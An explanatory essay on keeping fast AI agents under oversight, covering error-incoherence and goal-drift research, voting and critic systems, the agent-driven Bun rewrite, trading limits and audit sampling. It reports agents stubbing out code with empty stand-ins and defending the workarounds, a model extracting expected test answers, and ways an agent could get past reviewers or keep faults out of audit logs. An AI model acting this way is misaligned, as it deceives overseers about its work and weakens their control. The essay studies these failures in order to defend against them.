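For example, suppose the right answer is 100. An agent that answers 90 half the time and 110 half the time is right on average, so its mean squared error of 100 is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. Another agent answers 109 half the time and 111 half the time. Its bias is 10 and its variance is 1, so its mean squared error is 10² + 1 = 101 and its error-incoherence is about 0.01. The two errors are almost the same size, but someone who knew the second agent's bias could remove most of its error by subtracting 10 from each answer.

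The experiments covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed real software bugs (SWE-bench), and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would resist being shut down. In most experiments, the researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that applies to probabilities. For the software bugs, they recorded which tests each fix passed and compared that pattern with the pattern of a fix that passes every test.

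In every case, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could just be because hard questions take longer and produce more scattered errors, so Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question by whether they were longer or shorter than the median for that question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered. This is better evidence than the comparison between questions, but it doesn't establish that the extra length caused the scatter, since a model may go on for longer because it has become confused.

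Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, a setting that users can change, had a different effect from letting them reason at length on their own. The larger budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that it helps models correct their earlier mistakes.

The trend is the opposite of what we would see if errors simply added up, because systematic error would then grow faster than random error and make up more of the total. But that calculation assumed a constant bias per action, and on most of these tasks the models knew what they were supposed to do. Hägele and colleagues say they saw no meaningful mismatch between the goal their tasks rewarded and the goal people intended. Where there is such a mismatch, they expect bias to dominate as models improve.

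### Do larger models make more consistent errors?

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on the easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. For a given length of reasoning, models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence on the science questions.

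The researchers got a clearer result from small models they trained themselves on an artificial task. They used an ordinary optimiser, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by repeatedly stepping downhill. They recorded many of its paths and trained models of different sizes to predict each next step. Each model then started from a new point and followed its own predictions, so an early error affected every later step.

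As the models grew, both kinds of error shrank, but bias shrank much faster than variance. The larger models were close to the right result on average, but their individual results still varied. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. If this held for agents in general, a capable agent left alone would fail more often by making mistakes in pursuit of the right goal than by pursuing the wrong one. Whether it does hold is very uncertain, because the researchers gave every model perfect examples of a single, simple goal.

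Random error also has a well-known remedy, which is to average many attempts. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If an agent's squared bias is 1 and its variance is 3, averaging 32 attempts reduces the variance to about 0.09 and the total error from 4 to 1.09, nearly all of which is systematic.

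The researchers add that this is impractical for most real-world actions, because people usually can't restore the starting conditions and try again. Somebody can compare 32 agents' proposals for converting the hospital's records, but once one agent has deleted the old database, the other 31 can't try their own conversions.

### Where the hot mess came from

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis in 2023, after an informal survey of 14 scientists he knew, mostly from neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, AI models and organisations such as companies and governments. Five then ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis.

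Within each group, including organisations, the raters judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent. Organisations are supposed to keep inconsistent people on course, and Sohl-Dickstein suggests that their internal rules may still direct many people towards a goal more coherently than one person could manage. The ranking can't settle this, because it is hard to compare a government with a crow, and at least one rater rated every organisation as more intelligent than every individual.

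The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but very little about coherence, perhaps because they were answering different questions. Sohl-Dickstein asked them to consider how well a single utility function explained an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A large company may score badly on the first two simply because it does many unrelated things, even if it does each of them well. Sohl-Dickstein also recognised that a more intelligent entity could become less coherent yet more effective if its abilities grew faster than its coherence fell.

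### What a share of the error leaves out

Critics similarly complain that the 2026 paper's measure of incoherence captures what share of a model's error comes from variance, but not how often the model is wrong. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post from the same year, gives the example of a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one in a million. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever goes wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

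The post also objects to the paper's emphasis on cases where larger models were more incoherent. It points out that for Google's Gemma3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. A commenter adds that varied behaviour is sometimes correct. For example, a good rock-paper-scissors player has to be unpredictable, and a writer may want a different story each time.

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments and agreed with some of this. The author said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and that the team had not studied how few errors models make or whether errors within a single attempt resemble each other. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for AI alignment, especially for superintelligence. Later versions use the term "error-incoherence", and the accompanying post by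 Hägele and colleagues now describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

The paper still has some bearing on goals. Another commenter argues that a very capable agent with the wrong goal should fail the same way each time, because it would be able to achieve that goal. Scattered errors are therefore evidence against such an agent, though the commenter calls the evidence extremely weak. It would be even weaker for an agent that behaved well whenever it was being tested.

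For unsupervised work, the main gap in error-incoherence is that it compares separate attempts at a task, while goal retention concerns what happens within one attempt. If an agent forgets halfway through every migration that it must keep previous addresses, its errors are perfectly consistent across attempts, even though it loses part of its goal each time. Another agent might remember its instructions throughout but make a different typing error on each run. The second agent would have higher error-incoherence but be easier to correct.

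### Drifting from a goal and copying mistakes

Other experiments measure consistency within a single attempt. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then put them in situations that favoured a competing goal. Every model drifted to some degree, but the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text the agent had already seen, as though it were following its recent behaviour instead of its instructions.

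At the speed assumed earlier, an agent could write 100,000 tokens in 17 minutes, so that much work would be a short shift for a fast agent but a fairly long one for a person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also dates from 2024, and later models may keep their goals for much longer. The long tasks that agents complete in METR's tests suggest that they do, at least when nothing in the task pulls them towards another goal.

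*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that agents can also copy their own mistakes. To test execution alone, the researchers gave models the plan and all the necessary information. At each turn, the model only had to look up some numbers and add them to a running total. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, whereas the formula *p*ⁿ assumes it stays constant.

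The models' own earlier errors were part of the reason. When the researchers put more errors into the earlier turns, the models made more errors in the next ones. Larger models still showed this effect, but letting models reason before each answer greatly reduced it. The effect would produce the rising risk that Zhao's analysis hints at. However, these were 2025 models doing sums, and Hägele and colleagues' models were also at the frontier only in the summer of that year.

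If newer agents still copy their mistakes, correcting them early matters even when every error is easy to undo. In the hospital's migration, a reviewer who finds a faulty conversion after ten records can have the agent redo those ten. If she finds it after 10,000, the agent has processed another 9,990 records with a history that makes further mistakes more likely. Restoring the data wouldn't remove that history, so she might do better to start a fresh agent with the original instructions.

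## Can automated checks correct agents at their own speed?

An agent that converts 60,000 records an hour converts ten in 0.6 seconds. No person can catch a faulty conversion that quickly, but external correction could instead come from a test, a second AI model or a vote among several agents. If these checks are good enough, a fast agent may not need to be especially consistent, because they would find its errors about as quickly as it makes them.

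Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts. John von Neumann lectured on how to do this in 1952 and published the result in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He considered circuits made of simple logic gates, each of which sometimes gives the wrong output (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018, *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*). With enough redundancy, such as several gates doing the same job, a designer can make an error in the whole circuit as unlikely as she wants.

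No single part of the circuit has to be reliable, including the parts that compare the others. But the computer scientist Peter Gács (1986) points out that information stored anywhere in such a machine decays, so the machine has to restore it constantly, which takes a great many parts working in parallel.

### Voting on a thousand steps

Suppose an agent gets 5 percent of steps wrong. Instead of relying on one agent, a company could have several attempt each step and go with the majority. If three agents err independently, with probability *q* each, the majority is wrong with probability

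3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

which is about 0.7 percent when *q* is 5 percent. This assumes the worst case, in which agents that are wrong all give the same wrong answer. For a project of 1,000 steps that fails if any step is wrong, the results are:

| Voters per step | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | practically zero |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
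| 5 | 0.12% | 31% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 97% |

Using nine voters instead of five takes less than twice as much computation, and it turns a project that would probably fail into one that would almost certainly succeed. The voters can work at the same time, so the vote adds little delay.

The benefit of voting depends on the agents making different mistakes. Suppose a fifth of each agent's errors are perfectly correlated, so that on 1 percent of steps every agent gives the same wrong answer. Then the error rate can't fall below 1 percent, however many agents vote, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

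Even a small overlap in the agents' errors greatly lowers their chance of finishing. For a 90 percent chance, shared errors could affect no more than about one step in 9,500. Each agent makes a mistake on one step in 20, so only about one in 475 of its mistakes could be shared. Hägele and colleagues found the same limit when they averaged a model's answers.

### A million moves without a mistake

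The most impressive demonstration of voting used a children's puzzle called the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone could solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

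Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave every move to a new agent. It received the current position, the previous move and a strategy to follow, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. Several agents attempted each move, and the voting continued until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability *p* and there is only one rival answer, the correct answer wins with probability

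1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

This rule uses fewer votes than a fixed panel because voting ends quickly on easy steps. With the same 5 percent error rate, a lead of four gives a 99 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps and takes 4.4 votes per step on average. A lead of six gives a 98 percent chance of completing a million steps and takes 6.7 votes per step on average. So a project a thousand times as long needs only about 50 percent more votes per step.

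For the full puzzle they used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and required a lead of three. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

It also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, because these were signs of a confused agent. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, but beyond about 700 tokens the error rate rose to around one in ten.

Discarding suspicious answers helped mostly by reducing correlated errors. In a trial on 10,000 steps, two runs had no errors in common. In the full puzzle, though, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain, and discarding suspicious answers removed some of these cases. Meyerson and colleagues print two of the wrong answers to a move that needed 18 rounds of voting. In both, the agent mistook the bottom disk on the third peg for the top one and made the same illegal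 move. The two votes would have counted together against the correct move if the agents had not written down the resulting position differently.

The result bears on whether agents need consistent goals, because no agent in this system had to keep to a goal for longer than one move. The system stayed on its goal because an ordinary program passed along the strategy and the current position, and because external checks corrected the agents' errors.

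But the puzzle suits the method unusually well. Each move has one correct answer under the strategy, so a program can count votes by looking for identical text. The moves are about equally hard, and everything an agent needs to know fits in a short prompt. Converting patient records is a bit like this, but designing the new database isn't, since nine agents might propose nine reasonable designs. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to split up multiplication problems, and did well with five- and six-digit numbers. The researchers say it is an open question whether most important work can be split up this way.

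People also supplied the strategy, which works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, all 2,097,151 votes could be correct according to the strategy, and the tower would still end up on the wrong peg, the middle one.

### Teams with separate critics

When a task has no single right answer to vote on, some agents can criticise the work of others. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a system of more than 50 agents that their company, Isotopes AI, sells for financial analysis. A planning agent sets out what the result must satisfy before any work begins, and the user approves the plan. Other agents write and run the code. Critics then check the result against the plan and can veto the result, which sends the work back for another attempt. The critics and the agents they check run on models from different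 companies, in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

In 522 customer sessions, the critics approved the work on the first attempt 130 times and sent it back in the other 392. Users rejected the result after one or more retries in 41 sessions, or 7.9 percent of the total.

The company counts the remaining 92.1 percent as successes, but nobody compared the results with correct answers, so that figure includes any session in which the user overlooked a wrong total. Nobody measured how often the critics rejected correct work either, so some of the errors they reported may not have been errors.

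Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also multiply the share of sessions that needed correction by the share that each layer of critics missed. They get 7.8 percent, which they say matches the observed 7.9 percent. But all three shares come from the same 522 sessions, so apart from rounding, their product has to equal the observed rate of 41/522. The match therefore can't be used to tell whether the critics' mistakes were independent.

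One test had a known answer, a $40 discrepancy between nine invoices and an expense report. A single agent found it in 6 of 10 trials but sounded confident in all 10. The team of agents found it in 18 of 20. This is encouraging, but with so few trials, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

In a smaller follow-up, the single agent was asked to verify its work in five trials where it had found the discrepancy. In three of them, it changed its correct answer to a wrong one. Five trials on one task prove very little, but they suggest that self-correction is not always a substitute for a separate checker.

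The critics slowed the work down. The team took 4.2 minutes on the invoices, compared with one or two for the single agent. In customer sessions that needed retries, the retries accounted for 22 percent of the processing time and 39 percent of the customer's bill. That is expensive, but errors are still corrected in minutes instead of days.

### Reviewers that read every change

At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can be merged. Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its website for talking to Claude.

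The share may be only a third because these bugs had already passed whatever checks the company had at the time and were probably harder to spot than most. But the estimate covers only bugs that caused an incident. It also doesn't account for how many false alarms engineers would have had to read to find the real warnings, or whether they would have believed them.

Suppose a company triples its output, as He and colleagues' company did while AI reviews replaced many human ones. If the new code has as many of these serious bugs per line as the old code, and the automated reviewer catches a third of them, the company will still have twice as many incidents as before.

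Software developers disagree about whether automated reviewers can replace people. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected blog posts and forum threads on the question. Some of the writers argue that human review is no longer necessary. Others worry that developers who stop reviewing code will stop understanding their own software, which would also leave them less able to judge the automated reviewers.

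In a sample of public projects, human review of agents' changes has also become more common. More than half of the merged changes written by agents had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 this had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for changes written by people. The opposite happened at He and colleagues' company. The reviews may not be very independent, though, because for 40 percent of the agents' changes, the only person who looked at the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

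### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of bugs caused by mistakes in handling memory, so he wanted to move Bun from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He thinks it would have taken three engineers about a year. Sumner has a conflict of interest, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used one of Anthropic's unreleased models.

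The original program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272. If a careful reader covers 400 lines an hour (an assumed rate), reading the original would take about 33 working weeks and reading the new lines about 63, so nobody can have read them all in 11 days. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, or an hour's reading every 18 seconds.

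Much of the checking came from tests that existed before the port began. On one version of Linux, they make almost 1.4 million separate checks of Bun's behavior. The tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new program as they had on the old one. Sumner reports that the port passed them on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted.

Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, provided a formal check. A test shows that a program behaved properly on the inputs someone tried, while a formal check proves that it has some property on all inputs. Rust's compiler rules out several kinds of memory error this way. At one point it listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through. But it doesn't check whether Bun does what its users want, and about 4 percent of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is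 responsible for preventing some memory errors.

At least two other agents reviewed the code each agent wrote. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner instructed them to assume the change was wrong. They caught, for example, code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, watched what the agents were doing and made sure the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. Before merging, he checked that the tests were actually running. He mostly supervised the checks, and looked at samples of the work itself.

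By July he knew of 19 regressions, things that worked before the port but not after it, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the original program performed a necessary action inside a check. The equivalent Rust check is left out of the version users receive, so the action was missing there, though everything worked in the developers' own version. The writing agent and its reviewers were copies of Claude comparing two nearly identical lines, so this could well be a correlated error, though Sumner doesn't say how each mistake got through.

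Nineteen regressions is a small number for a change of this size, but it includes only those that someone had noticed. Claude Code has run on the new Bun since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own copy. Sumner says barely anyone noticed the switch. That rules out a disaster, but subtle faults could take longer to find.

The port was also close to an ideal case for automated checking, because almost any question about what the new program should do could be answered by checking the old one. A team building a new product has no such reference, and if its agents write the tests as well as the code, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

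### Who checks the checks?

The main objection to automated checking is that somebody has to write the tests and make sure the reviewing models work well. If other agents do this, somebody has to check them too, but having people do it seems to slow the work to human speed again.

The best reply is that people can review standards much less often than they review actions. During the port, Sumner asked the agents to get all the code to compile. They took this as permission to replace functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, and began adding long comments to defend their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Both problems stopped after that one edit and a few hours of work.

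Bun's team has since set up a program that feeds unusual inputs to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review. Automated checking on this scale can therefore produce few enough fixes for a person to read in an afternoon.

The hospital's manager could similarly spend a day on a test that compares every field of every record in the old and new databases. The test would check 60,000 records an hour and flag the first one with a missing address. She would need to revisit it only when the contract or the databases changed. Her supervisory bandwidth would be the same, but the demand on it would no longer grow with the agents' speed.

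She can also check the test without reading everything it approves, by planting errors and counting how many it catches. If it catches all 300 planted errors, she can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of errors like them. That estimate doesn't cover other kinds of error, and if it never occurs to her that a field could go missing, she won't plant that error. And if an agent that treats previous addresses as optional writes the list of fields to compare, the test will leave them out just as the conversion did.

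Fast agents are also more likely than people to get bad work past a checker, because they can retry so easily. Suppose a reviewing model wrongly approves 1 percent of bad attempts, and an agent has a task that it can't do. If the reviewer's errors are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that it will approve at least one of 100 attempts. Retries eventually get good work past an overly strict critic, as Vijayaraghavan and colleagues argue, but they eventually get bad work through too. Of their 392 sessions that needed retries, 109 took six or more. A limit on retries helps, and their system does bring in the user after repeated failures. The agent's goal also matters, because an agent that aims to pass the test, like the model that METR caught extracting expected answers, will deliberately search for the checker's gaps.

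Better checkers can reduce all of these errors, but they can't do much about a wrong specification. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say that in the 41 sessions users rejected, the critics lacked the information they needed. For instance, the request was ambiguous, or the user wanted different colours in a chart. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues regard this as a practical floor for automated checking on tasks like theirs, though they inferred it from a single product.

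Suppose the hospital's staff have for years typed patients' allergies into a field called "remarks", and the new system doesn't show remarks on the screens that nurses use. The contract requires every field to survive the move, and this one does, so the manager's test passes. Nine agents could vote on every record and all be right, and a reviewing model that compared the work with the contract would find no violations. A nurse who knew the patients would probably see the problem after opening a few new records, if someone showed them to her before the hospital started relying on them.

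## Can limits, pauses and reversible actions make slow human review sufficient?

The nurse who would notice the misplaced allergies doesn't have to work as fast as the agents, as long as the hospital keeps using the old database until she has checked the new one. The conversion took an afternoon and her review might take three days, but an error in the new database does no harm before anyone uses it.

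More generally, supervisors don't have to follow every action if agents can't do much damage before somebody responds.

### A bound on the damage

The damage that agents can do before a correction takes effect is at most

action rate × correction delay × greatest damage per action

Suppose agents order a hospital's supplies. They place 600 orders an hour, no order can exceed $5,000, and two hours pass before someone notices a fault and stops them. If every order in those two hours is worthless, the hospital loses 600 × 2 × $5,000, or $6 million. It can reduce any of the three factors, or cap the total:

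| Safeguard | Greatest loss |
|---|---|
| None | $6,000,000 |
| Agents may place only 60 orders an hour | $600,000 |
| A program pauses all orders within six minutes of a fault | $300,000 |
| No order may exceed $500 | $600,000 |
| Suppliers take back any order for a $20 fee | $24,000 |
| Agents may spend $50,000, then must wait until a person has reviewed the orders | $50,000 |

With the $50,000 total cap, the greatest possible loss doesn't depend on how fast the agents work. Agents that are a hundred times faster reach the cap sooner and then wait. A daily cap is much weaker, because $50,000 a day adds up to more than $18 million in a year if nobody notices the fault.

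Because the correction delay includes the time to notice an error, a stop button that works within a second makes little difference if nobody looks at the orders for two hours. The formula leaves out damage that continues after the agents stop, as it could if one of them had published a password.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, did a similar calculation in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). By then, trading programs could send more than 1,000 orders a second. If nobody noticed a faulty program for two minutes, it could send 120,000 orders of 300 shares at $20 each, worth $720 million in total. The loss would normally be smaller because the broker could resell the unwanted shares. Stock markets are a good place to test the bound because people there have long supervised programs much faster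 than themselves.

### Limits that act before the trade

The SEC published that calculation to explain a new rule. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. Traders called this "naked" access. It saved time, but a broker might not know what its customers were trading and could not stop them.

The market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations § 240.15c3–5, 2011) ended the practice. It requires a broker's systems to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset limit, and any order that looks like a mistake because of its price or size or because it duplicates another. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so customers can't switch them off. At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify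 them.

Software therefore applies the limits as fast as orders arrive, while people set and review those limits at their own pace. The limits should still hold even if the trading program is badly designed or broken.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, about a year after brokers had to start complying with most of the rule, Knight Capital lost control of its order router. The firm handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

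The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test the function again. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had formerly switched Power Peg on, so when orders with that flag reached the eighth server, they started the old function, which kept sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

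In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it hadn't meant to sell. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 automated emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

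If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Knight eventually lost about 7 percent of the value of its unwanted positions. If it had stopped at $2 million, the same percentage loss would have been about $140,000. This is a rough estimate, and a limit that low might have interrupted legitimate trading on other days, but a limit a hundred times as high would still have prevented most of the loss.

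Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the router first would have given staff as long as they needed to find the cause, and they could have done it without understanding the fault.

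Knight had also reviewed its controls before the rule took effect. Its compliance department listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm met the rule, but it didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it responded with changes aimed at that particular mistake. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The firm had human review at long intervals, but that review hadn't produced a limit that could stop the router.

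### A five-second pause

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the damage came from many programs reacting to one another. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes from a report on it by the staffs of the SEC and the futures market regulator. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other traders, including fast automated ones, passed contracts back and forth, volume rose, and so did the number of contracts the program aimed to sell.

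The E-mini's price fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. By then the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. The selling program kept selling until 2:51, according to the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

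CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery by allowing traders to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in saying so, but Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses of this kind. Nobody can know how the price would have moved without the pause. The recovery is also poor evidence for human review, because few people can have understood what was happening in five seconds, which is about how long an adult takes to read 20 words. More likely, the pause interrupted a chain of reactions among programs long enough for willing buyers to return.

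The pause also covered only one market. Sell orders for individual shares kept arriving with few buyers to meet them, and between 2:40 and 3:00 pm more than 20,000 trades took place at least 60 percent away from 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. The exchanges were able to cancel more than 20,000 trades because they had a record of every trade and because buyers generally had up to three business days to pay, so most of the money had not yet moved.

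### Price bands

Regulators and exchanges later built a pause into the trading of individual shares. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, explains that each share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $100 and the band is 5 percent, nobody can buy or sell the share below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

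The band blocks an absurd trade at once, whatever caused it. The five-minute pause gives a person time to read the news and decide whether the company really has lost value.

Price bands began as a trial in April 2013, and the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made them permanent. The exchanges reported that fewer trades had to be cancelled under the bands. They also cited a study by SEC economists that found some evidence, depending on the method, that the bands reduced extreme, short-lived price swings more than the simpler pauses they replaced. This evidence is moderately good, though the exchanges were arguing for their own plan.

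The bands also needed a lot of adjustment. On 24 August 2015, a turbulent day, there were problems with how trading restarted after a pause, and the exchanges changed their procedures to avoid pausing the same share repeatedly. Until the 2019 order, the bands also narrowed at 9:45 each morning, and more than a fifth of the times a share hit its band or paused were in the next five minutes. A securities industry group said some of these halts happened only because traders hadn't updated their prices in time.

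### From orders to open-ended tasks

None of these safeguards relies on programs having consistent goals. The selling program of May 2010 pursued its goal consistently, selling at its target rate through the fall, the pause and the recovery. This was dangerous because its goal took no account of price. A price band stops trades outside the band whether the program behind them is broken, badly specified or working perfectly.

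An AI agent can be tolerable for the same reason. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These losses were trivial, mainly because the agent ran a very small shop.

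A spending cap doesn't limit the harm an agent can do through messages. In the first experiment Claude also proposed to deliver products in person, and when told that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. If the hospital's agent could send email, one false message about a patient's dose might do more harm than all its purchases. Nobody can say in advance how much harm the worst possible message would do, so the damage bound can't be calculated. The hospital can still restrict which actions are available, for instance by letting the agent draft emails that only a person can send.

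Brokers can also send every order to an exchange through the same control, whereas an agent with a web browser, email and the ability to run code may have several ways to achieve the same result. If it can't pay a supplier, it could ask an employee to do it. Trading programs don't normally look for another route when a broker rejects an order, but a persistent agent might, since getting round obstacles is part of what makes it useful.

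A limit on an agent therefore has to cover everything that matters, be enforceable by a program, and be impossible for the agent to change. Such limits are feasible for payments, deleted files and the number of records changed. They are much harder to set for a task like advising patients, where the harm depends on the meaning of what the agent says.

### Checking 300 actions out of ten million

Limits keep the damage small for a while, but somebody still has to discover the fault. A reviewer who can't check every action can check a random sample. If a fault affects 1 percent of actions, each random check has a 99 percent chance of missing it. The chance that 300 checks all miss it is

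0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so she has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one faulty action. The total number of actions hardly matters. The result is practically the same for ten thousand actions as for ten million, which makes sampling one of the few kinds of review that don't become harder as agents speed up.

Rarer faults are much harder to find:

| Share of actions with the fault | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
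|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

At 60 checks an hour, reviewing samples of about 300, 3,000 and 30,000 actions would take about 5, 50 and 500 hours. If 0.01 percent of ten million actions are faulty, there are a thousand faulty actions, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly include none of them.

A reviewer can also sample actions continuously. Suppose she checks 60 random actions an hour while the agents take 60,000, or one in a thousand. However common a new fault is, it will produce about a thousand faulty actions on average before she sees one. That takes about a minute if the fault affects every action, and a couple of hours if it affects one in a hundred. If each faulty action costs $10, the average loss before she finds the fault is about $10,000, plus any further losses while she stops the agents. If the agents become ten times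 faster and she still checks 60 actions an hour, the average loss is ten times as large.

In a simple random sample, a $10 order is as likely to be checked as a $5,000 order, so the sample can easily miss the action that matters most. Financial auditors often sample dollars instead of invoices, which makes a $5,000 invoice 500 times as likely to come up as a $10 one. A hospital could also have a person check every action above a certain size. If there are only a few such actions a day, the reviewer is less likely to approve them out of habit.

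Sampling works even less well against faults that are hard to recognise. If the reviewer spots only half of the faulty actions she looks at, her chance of finding a fault that affects 1 percent of actions falls from 95 to 78 percent. If she can't recognise the fault at all, for example because the contract she checks against is wrong, no sample size is enough. An agent that can tell which actions she will check, or can edit the log she samples from, could also keep its faults out of the sample. The Indonesian officials Olken studied gave more jobs to relatives, a practice the auditors didn't examine. The reviewer should therefore choose the sample after the agents have acted, from a record they can't change.

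### How long an action stays reversible

If an action can be undone, the most damage it can do is smaller, often no more than the trouble of reversing it. But the action has to stay reversible for longer than the correction delay. Holding an email in an outbox for an hour makes little difference if the reviewer needs five hours to find a fault. A hospital that kept backups for only a week would lose the good copy if it took nine days to respond, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

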